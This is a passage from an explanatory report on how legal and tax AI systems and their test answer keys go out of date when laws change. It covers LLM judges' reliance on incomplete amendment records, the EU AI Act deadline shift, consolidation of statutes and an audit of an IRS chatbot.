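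With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. The warning was that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, record and warning |
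|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judges usually approved the wrong answer without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help them catch the errors they had missed because of the incomplete record. When the judges could report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the others rarely or never did.

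With the warning, three of the judges did about as well as they had with the texts alone, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. But the warning also brought back false alarms. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly described as replaced.

| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 6 |
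| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The record was correct for every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case should not have raised more false alarms. The warned judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. Relying on the record initially was reasonable, since nothing had suggested it was incomplete.

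It may be better to keep the two checks separate, with a program looking up the record and the judge reading only the texts. Based on the published results, this combination would have caught 47 of the 48 errors with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. The warned judges caught 46 with Gemini, 47 with GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 29 with Gemma. The judge would still raise false alarms, but a person could review the cases where its verdict conflicts with the record. The researchers didn't test this arrangement.

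Finding replacements from the text alone would probably be harder in law, where an amending act such as Germany's FISG looks nothing like the Commercial Code it changes. Most of the internet standards in the experiment had almost the same title as their successors. For the 15 that didn't, GPT-5.5 caught 13 errors from the texts alone, Gemini 11, Claude seven and Gemma two. The experiment also covered only the replacement of whole documents. It did not test the error in the G-GmbH case, where the system applies the newer liability limit to an earlier audit, because none of its answers cited a successor for a date before the successor existed.

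### Exact matching or a judge?

Researchers also use LLM judges to score tests, and the French and German teams disagree about whether they should. Cymbler and colleagues argue that a judge shares the bias it is meant to detect. If a model answers "25%" to a question about French corporate tax in 2018, when the key gives 33⅓%, a judge that also associates the tax with 25% may accept the answer. They therefore use exact matching, in which a program searches the reply for the article number and the figure, allowing for small rounding differences. Anyone who disputes a score can check the key against the dated text of the law.

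Some evidence supports their concern, though it comes from general questions rather than law. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answer in the key with a different one and asked judges to score by the new key. The judges tended to follow their own knowledge when the key contradicted it. When the new key matched what they already believed, they were almost as accurate as with the original, so they evidently understood the task. *Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o and warns that stronger models may have it too.

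These judges gave too little weight to the key, whereas those in the amendment-record experiment gave too much to the record. Judges may override what they are given when they have a firm belief of their own, and otherwise accept it. The judges given the record may have had no firm belief about whether an obscure internet standard was still in force. If this explanation is right, a judge would be most likely to ignore the key on well-known rules, such as a headline tax rate.

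Prior and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge and compared its scores with those of a legal expert on 192 answers. Overall agreement was good, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.751, but it varied:

| Answers compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the outcome was correct | 0.860 |
| Whether the answer cited the right provisions | 0.549 |
| Questions about recent changes | 0.821 |
| Questions about older law that depend on one provision | 0.696 |
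| Answers based on the dated archive | 0.733–0.805 |
| Answers from memory or web search | 0.593–0.639 |

Agreement was lower for answers produced without the archive, which were also the most likely to apply the wrong version. This lower agreement is a reason to be cautious about small differences between systems. But it is unlikely to explain ChatGPT-5.1's 36-point gap in correct outcomes between web search and the archive, especially as the judge was most reliable on outcomes.

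Only one expert scored the German answers, so it is unclear how closely two lawyers would have agreed. Human scores are an imperfect standard too. When Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students label 200 replies as current, outdated or unclear, the students initially agreed on only 76%. After the disagreements were resolved, the LLM judge matched the final labels on 185 of the 200. The judge was given both the current and the outdated answer, so it mainly had to decide which one the reply resembled. This should make it rely less on what it learned in training, although Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it without the two answers.

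In the auditor's case, exact matching could find "€1 million" in a reply but couldn't show whether the model had understood why the company can't recover the rest. The French team describes a program that looks for the figure anywhere in the reply, so a model could pass by listing every corporate tax rate since 1993. Checking for the article number adds little, because most of the questions already contain it. Exact matching also works much better for questions answered by a single figure than for yes-or-no questions, such as the German case about the blood sample.

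Neither exact matching nor a judge reliably detects an outdated answer key. Exact matching will reject every correct answer that differs from the key. A judge that ignores the key may accept the correct answer if it has learned the new rule, but ignoring the key could also lead it to accept today's rate as the answer to a question about 2018.

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by testing judges on a few hundred amended provisions. For each provision, they would write one reply that applies the right version and one that applies the wrong version, then ask judges to score both replies twice, with a correct answer key and with an outdated one. Half the questions should concern current law and half past law. If the judges followed correct keys even for past law, the German method would be sound. If they often accepted today's rule for an earlier year, a program should check the figures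 and the judge should assess only the reasoning. The scores given with outdated keys would show whether judges notice that the key itself is wrong.

### How two tax tests handle the year

Vals AI's *TaxEval* contains more than 1,500 questions that tax and finance experts wrote and double-checked. About 16% are in the category "Updates and Current Affairs", where answer keys are especially likely to become outdated. Vals AI has dealt with outdated answers mainly by replacing the whole test. Its April 2025 page, *TaxEval v2*, describes the current version as completely new. The changelog since then lists no corrected answer keys. Its only entry, from November 2025, records a change of judge from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the older model was no longer available.

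Vals AI has since archived the test because scores had stopped rising, with the best model at 80.38%. The remaining errors could come from hard questions, from the judge or from answer keys that are wrong or outdated, and the published scores can't show which. Sixteen models scored between 74.98% and 75.88%. If a tenth of the keys in the "updates" category were outdated, that would affect about 1.6% of all questions, enough to change the order of those models. Vals AI could look for questions where many recent models give the same answer and it differs from the key. An expert should check those keys first, though the models might share a mistake.

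Naming the tax year in a question protects its answer key from later changes in the law, but not from an error in the original answer. One published question asks how much tax a married couple with an income of $300,000 owes for 2023 on $20,000 of taxable interest and a $40,000 gain from the sale of an artwork. The answer key gives $18,280, which appears to consist of 24% tax on the interest, 28% on the gain and a 3.8% surtax on both. But 28% is only the maximum rate for collectibles, and this couple would be in the 24% bracket, so the correct answer seems to be $16,680.

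Vals AI's newer test, Tax Agent Bench, has 391 questions in six categories, one of which covers recent changes and comparisons between tax years. One public question is how New York and California treat a tax credit "for calendar tax year 2025". According to one published reply, starting in 2026, California changes the consequences of missing a June payment. An answer key on that point could be correct for 2025 and wrong for 2026, so the question has to include the year.

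For each question, experts wrote a list of points to check, about 24 on average, of which about 40% are compulsory. GPT-5.4 checks the replies against these lists. A reply that misses a compulsory point scores zero, so one outdated compulsory point could fail an otherwise perfect answer. In the public example, 11 of 18 models scored zero because they missed the same compulsory point about New York, though there is no sign that this point is outdated.

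Vals AI also checks citations:

task score = score on the required points × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of cited sources that are real and authoritative)

Like other citation checks, this one catches invented sources but not outdated ones. Only the lists of required points can catch outdated sources, and Vals AI's published description gives no schedule for reviewing them.

### What a key needs in order to expire safely

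An answer key for tax or benefits needs three things besides the answer: an as-of date, the version of the source it rests on, and the date when someone last reviewed it. In March 2025, a key for the US standard deduction could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is a single person's standard deduction for tax year 2025? |
| Answer | $15,000 |
| As-of date | Tax year 2025 |
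| Source version | The law in force on 1 March 2025 and the IRS announcement of October 2024 |
| Last review | 1 March 2025 |

The as-of date ties the question to one year, so the key doesn't expire when the 2026 amount comes out. The source version links the key to the law, so when Congress changed the deduction in July 2025, a program could have found every key that relied on the old provision and suspended it until an expert entered $15,750. The review date helps catch changes that an amendment record doesn't show, such as a court ruling or a new figure in administrative guidance. A key should stop counting as valid when its source changes or its review is overdue, whichever comes first.

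A test should keep the old answer alongside the current one so that it can count outdated replies separately from replies that are wrong for other reasons, since the two need different fixes. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, separates outdated answers from failures to find any answer. It uses the validity years in its source data to determine which facts are current.

A realistic test should also include questions without a year, such as "What is the standard deduction?" These need a series of answer keys, each with the dates when it is valid. The program would normally choose the key for the date of the test, but it would have to score stored replies by the date when the model gave them.

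Some tests already have part of this. The French team linked each key to a dated version of an article and checked all 221 answers against the text, but a later review still found eight questions with mistakes or unclear dates. DAPLab calculates its TaxLab answers from rules linked to official sources, so when the law changes, its researchers can correct a rule once and recalculate every return that depends on it.

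AI can make reviews cheaper, but it shouldn't make the final decision. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 looking up current answers to 798 questions, or about six cents each. At the accuracy they measured, around 84 of those answers would be wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports worse results from using AI to build a key for India's rooftop-solar rules. Human reviewers reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases, and the paper bases none of its main findings on that key. A cheap search is still useful for finding keys that may have changed, so an expert can review those first.

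While keys are suspended, the test results should include the number of questions left out and the rules they cover. In the example of models A and B, the ten questions that would be suspended are the only ones on which A does better.

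## Who keeps the reference current, and how quickly?

An expert can correct a suspended answer key only if someone has noticed that the law changed. All four views depend on such a person. Live search needs an official or a publisher to correct a web page, an archive needs an editor to add a version, and a tax engine needs a programmer to enter the new figure. A human adviser must have read about the change before the client calls.

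A complete update has eight steps:

1. Detect the change by monitoring official gazettes, agency announcements and court rulings.
2. Establish its dates, including when it enters into force, when it first applies and which earlier cases it leaves alone.
3. Write the new version and close the validity window of the old one without deleting it.
4. Have someone with legal knowledge compare the new version with the official source and approve it.
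5. Rebuild the search index and clear any cache that still holds the old text or answers based on it.
6. Rerun the tests, including those for earlier years.
7. Record what changed, when, and who approved it.
8. Warn people who received the old answer and may still act on it.

Overwriting the old text in the third step makes a system worse at past cases. In the Thai tests by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the models' answers about repealed law matched the court's decision 58.4% of the time with the repealed text and 53.9% with no text. The difference is modest, perhaps because a model can often predict who won without the text.

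Occasionally a law's current text includes its earlier requirements. The current German rules on minimum numbers of hospital operations, for example, list the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery as 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. Bae found that, for the years when a minimum changed, programs based on this text did as well as programs based on the version then in force. Most statutes don't include earlier requirements, so the current text can't replace an archive.

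### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for benefits. For AI in certain regulated products, listed in Annex I, they were due to start a year later.

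On Friday 24 July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force the following Monday and postponed both deadlines because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. A reference corpus that gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline for credit scoring had been correct for almost two years and became wrong that Monday.

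Detecting this change should have been easy. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) appeared on 19 November. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments in March and, on 16 June, a text that matched the final act. A careful team could have drafted its new entry in June and activated it on 27 July. Activating it in June would have been a mistake, because the new dates weren't yet law.

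Establishing the dates was harder, because the Omnibus didn't move them all in the same way:

| Duty or ban | Date before the Omnibus | Date after it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
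| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

A program that replaced every "2 August 2026" with "2 December 2027" would have introduced new errors, because the transparency duties still started on the original date. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) warned companies on 27 July not to overlook those duties.

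A simple archive might not show every stored answer that needs a new version when a date changes. The start dates are in Article 113, while the duties are in other articles. Article 9, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks. If a stored answer about this duty cites only Article 9, an alert about Article 113 won't lead anyone to it. Stored answers about older systems need correcting too. Article 111 exempts many systems that were on the market before the duties began, and it used to contain the August 2026 date but now refers to the dates in Article 113.

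The archive's record for Article 9 should keep both start dates and note when each was in force, as de Martim recommends, so that an answer that was correct in June doesn't later look like a mistake.

A lawyer can then check the entries against the Official Journal before engineers rebuild the index and clear the caches. The team should test the live system and not just the corpus, since Chen and colleagues found that some AI services still relied on old copies of a page a day or more after it changed. Three questions would catch the likeliest mistakes:

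- When must a credit-scoring provider comply? (The date moved.)
- When do the transparency duties start? (For most of them, the date didn't move.)
- What was the deadline for credit scoring under the law of 1 July 2026? (The old date is still correct.)

The amendment record should list every provision that changed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* found that LLM judges may rely on an incomplete record over the texts they are given.

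A company that asked in May may have been spending money to meet a deadline that no longer exists. The provider can warn that company only if it has stored the provisions and dates behind each answer, along with a way to reach the customer. A chatbot with anonymous users has no contact details, but it could display a notice when someone reopens the conversation. Customers who asked only about transparency duties whose deadlines didn't change don't need a warning.

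### How soon official texts catch up

The Official Journal published the changes to the AI Act as a list of edits, so anyone who wanted the amended text had to apply them or wait for a consolidated version. *Consolidation of the European Union legislation and codification*, an EU Council note from about 2016, reports that most consolidated versions appear within a few weeks of the amendment. If that is still typical, a team that waited for one in July 2026 would have missed the original deadline. The law firm Osborne Clarke produced a marked-up copy of the whole Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 30 July, six days after the Omnibus appeared.

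EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, a help page on the EU's legal website, also describes the official consolidated text as a documentation tool with no legal effect. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology* explains that editors normally leave out some acts, such as those on the day-to-day management of agricultural matters. For the rest, they date each version by when the amendments apply, which is useful for an archive.

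France also gives legal force only to the original text and its amendments. Staff at the state publisher work each amendment into the consolidated text by hand, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023). But a French team can download every dated version from the official database, so it has much less to build.

*Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) notes that the US Code has official historical versions, while the German government's site offers only the current text of each law. Even that text can be out of date. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) found that an act on privacy in telecommunications, in effect since 14 May 2024, had still not been added to the site by 30 July 2025, more than 14 months later. This single example doesn't show how long the delay typically is.

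They also describe a court that applied outdated rules. In October 2019 the higher administrative court of Baden-Württemberg banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. It relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017. The new limits were five decibels higher and predated the stadium's building permit, which was issued in November 2018. They don't attribute the mistake to a late consolidated text, so the case mainly shows that qualified people with access to the law can still apply the wrong version.

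In the UK, editors at the National Archives apply amendments to the texts on legislation.gov.uk. infolaw's *Bringing the statute book up to date*, an old article from a British legal information service, reports that fewer than half of the revised texts were fully current when it was written. By about 2018, according to infolaw, the editors were applying over 70,000 amendments a year, up from 30,000 two years earlier, and expected to clear the backlog by the end of that year with few exceptions. One was the Taxes Management Act 1970, which needed extra work. Access to Law's *Legislation.gov.uk*, an undated guide, says over 95% of Acts are fully up to date. That could be too optimistic for someone who asks mostly about tax, because it is a share of Acts rather than of the questions people ask.

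The Open Data Institute explains that editors must apply amendments in chronological order to produce a correct version for each date. One difficult amendment could therefore hold up later ones. According to *Limitations*, a page for programmers who use the UK site's data, the site marks provisions with known amendments that the editors haven't yet applied. Other countries would do well to copy this feature. A chatbot could check for the mark and send the question to a person instead of quoting the text. The page refers to a database that the site has since replaced, so a developer should check how the marks work now.

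A version's text can help confirm its date. In 161 of 259 pairs of successive UK versions, Stuhlmann and colleagues found that the newer text included an amendment note with the same date as the version. A program could confirm those dates automatically and leave the other 38% to an editor.

Commercial publishers provide similar signals. LexisNexis' *UK Legislation Status Snapshots* describes a service that labels individual provisions as in force, no longer in force, or not yet or only partly in force. A firm considering such a service should ask how soon after a change the publisher updates the label, because the label alone doesn't show that.

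Few teams can treat every amendment as urgent, and an amendment's length is a poor guide to its importance. In the Thai study, the scores of models that had the current text fell more for longer amendments, but the correlation was small. Whether the amendment changed the rule mattered much more. An editor could therefore start with amendments that change a rule and leave purely editorial ones for later.

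### Can a model write the new version?

A model that could apply amendments reliably would remove much of the delay. Prior and colleagues (2025) tested this on German law. They took daily copies of the official website from 2019 to 2025, removed the duplicates, and matched each change to the amending act in the federal gazette. GPT-4.1 extracted the amendments and their dates from the gazette's PDF files. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new paragraph from the old one and the amendment. The researchers counted a result as exact only if it matched the official text character for character, ignoring spaces and non-printing characters.

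They tested 908 single amendments and 117 chains, in which the model had to apply an average of 2.79 amendments one after another.

| Law | Single amendments | Exact | Chains | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 162 | 76% | 28 | 29% |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59% | 9 | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 53% | 37 | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30% | 43 | 2% |
| All four | 908 | 50% | 117 | 21% |

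Chains of amendments are harder because one error can cause another. If one amendment inserts "10,000 euros" and the next changes those words, a model that fails to insert them has nothing to change. For the Income Tax Act, only one chain in 43 came out exactly right.

Results looked much better on measures of similarity. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the Income Tax Act scored 0.99 out of 1 for single amendments, the highest of the four laws, although it had the fewest exact matches. Tax provisions are often long and amendments short, so a model can copy almost everything correctly and still get the new figure wrong. If a model left €1 million in section 323 of the Commercial Code instead of changing it to €1.5 million, the text would be nearly identical to the correct version.

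A legal expert then examined 100 of the inexact results. In 27, the differences were cosmetic or barely affected the meaning, and in 24 the effect was limited or technical. But 36 materially changed the section, and 12 made a major change or affected important rights. If single amendments had the same mix of errors, about 24% of them would have produced a seriously wrong text. The expert judged that 78 of the 100 needed only small, local corrections, but the review still wouldn't be quick because someone has to find the error first.

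The low score for tax law partly reflects the test itself. The gazette's multi-column pages caused extraction errors, which the researchers think explain much of the poor result. GPT-4.1-mini was also a small model, and current models would probably do better. On the other hand, the test left out five gazette documents with retroactive changes, because the official website doesn't show those changes for the earlier period. Tax law contains many retroactive changes, including the 2025 increase in the US standard deduction.

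Another risk is that the instructions required the model to always give an effective date. A model that can't find the date may make up a plausible one. In a working update process, the model should be able to leave the field blank so that a person looks for the date.

Results from earlier systems suggest that the format of the official text matters a lot. The 2025 study cites a Japanese program that used just 16 text patterns and reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files, while a similar Greek system started at 37.1% on inconsistent PDFs. It also notes that more than half of real amendments were too long for the model that *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025) used to rewrite French laws. Governments that publish amendments as structured data could therefore help as much as better models.

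Silber proposes translating each French amendment into a small computer program that carries out the edits. If the amendment replaces words that aren't in the old text, the program can stop and report the problem, while a model asked to rewrite the provision may produce a fluent paragraph anyway. A team could also let the model write the new text and have a program list every difference from the old version. An editor would then check that each difference matches an instruction in the amending act and that no instruction was missed.

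### A chatbot that nobody was measuring

The IRS doesn't systematically check the answers given by its chat service for people with unpaid tax or missing returns. The service's automated chatbot, launched in December 2021, gives preprogrammed responses without using generative AI, and users can go on to a live chat with an employee. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit published on 15 June, found that the IRS had no performance measures for the chatbot or the live chat, although it had made the live chat permanent a year earlier.

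In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The search box did much worse. Of 53 terms the auditors typed in, 44 got a response that was insufficient or didn't recognise the term, and some produced computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

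The IRS also lacked reliable data about the live chats. One of its reports showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three. For 2023 and 2024, the reports listed 613,056 chats but 635,684 codes for how they had ended. Managers knew the numbers didn't match but hadn't investigated why.

At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had been helpful and told them that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. Officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Ignoring this feedback would deprive a service that gives tax figures of one of the easiest ways to detect an outdated answer.

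TIGTA made nine recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them. They included checking the data, setting standards for effectiveness, letting users write comments, and repairing the links and responses. The IRS said it had already acted on four, including by introducing performance reviews for the employees who handle live chats. Its plans for the others were often vague. In response to the recommendation on standards, for example, it promised to evaluate its data, identify possible measures and then make its own recommendations.

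The auditors reported the broken links and weak responses in June 2025, and the IRS has since said that it corrected them. TIGTA (2026) still lists the recommendation to fix them as open, perhaps because it also covered the Spanish search box, which the IRS had only requested from its supplier. The auditors didn't separately test how often the chatbot gave outdated law. But an organisation that takes months to find and repair a broken link is unlikely to notice quickly when a threshold changes.

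Someone also has to be responsible for each system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 126 AI projects in the IRS's inventory in June 2025. Eleven had taken at least a year or two to get onto the list, and some tools were missing from it. No part of the agency was responsible for managing AI investments as a whole, and one research group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. If a tool isn't on any list, nobody can make sure it gets the new figures.

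Rules already require some of this work. US law obliges the IRS to develop measures for its chat services, and federal guidance requires it to survey users and act on the results. The audit found that the IRS was doing neither properly, so a requirement alone isn't enough. In the EU, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to review risks regularly and maintain a quality management system. The Omnibus postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027 for banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness. A chatbot that only explains tax rules would probably not count as high-risk.

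### Measuring the delay

An organisation can show that its update process works by measuring how long people keep getting the old answer after the law changes:

delay = date of the last outdated answer − date of the change

The date of a change should be the day the new law became official or the day it took effect, whichever is later. The Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, so the date of that change is 27 July. For the retroactive increase in the US standard deduction, the date is 4 July 2025, when the president signed the act. Counting from the start of that tax year would give a six-month delay even to a provider that updated immediately.

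Update delay is better measured to the last outdated answer than to the first correct one. Suppose a provider gave its first correct answer about the AI Act on 29 July, but a cached copy of the old text kept producing wrong answers until 3 August. The provider could claim a delay of two days, although some customers got the old date for a week. A credit-scoring company that got the old date on 3 August would have been led to believe that it was already breaking the law. If 40 people a day asked about the deadline, up to 280 could have received the wrong date.

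An average delay can hide the worst failures, because a change that nobody detects has no end date and is left out. So someone outside the update team should compile the list of changes from the official gazette and agencies' announcements. The provider should report how many of these changes it missed, and the median and longest delay for the rest. It should also count corrections it made too early and answers it changed by mistake, such as giving a new date for a transparency duty whose date hadn't changed. Finally, it could report how many of the people who needed a warning got one before they filed a return or made a payment.

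Outside testers could compare the four approaches by asking several services the same questions every day for a year. The questions should cover expected annual adjustments, sudden amendments, retroactive changes and figures that appear only in official guidance. Testers would start before each change and continue for several weeks afterwards, and would include some questions about the old rule to check that the update hadn't erased it. If live search gave the new answers within a day and the archives took three weeks, firms with an archive should add a search of the official gazette for recent amendments. If live search switched quickly but also gave the new rule for earlier years, its speed would be little use to a company like G-GmbH.
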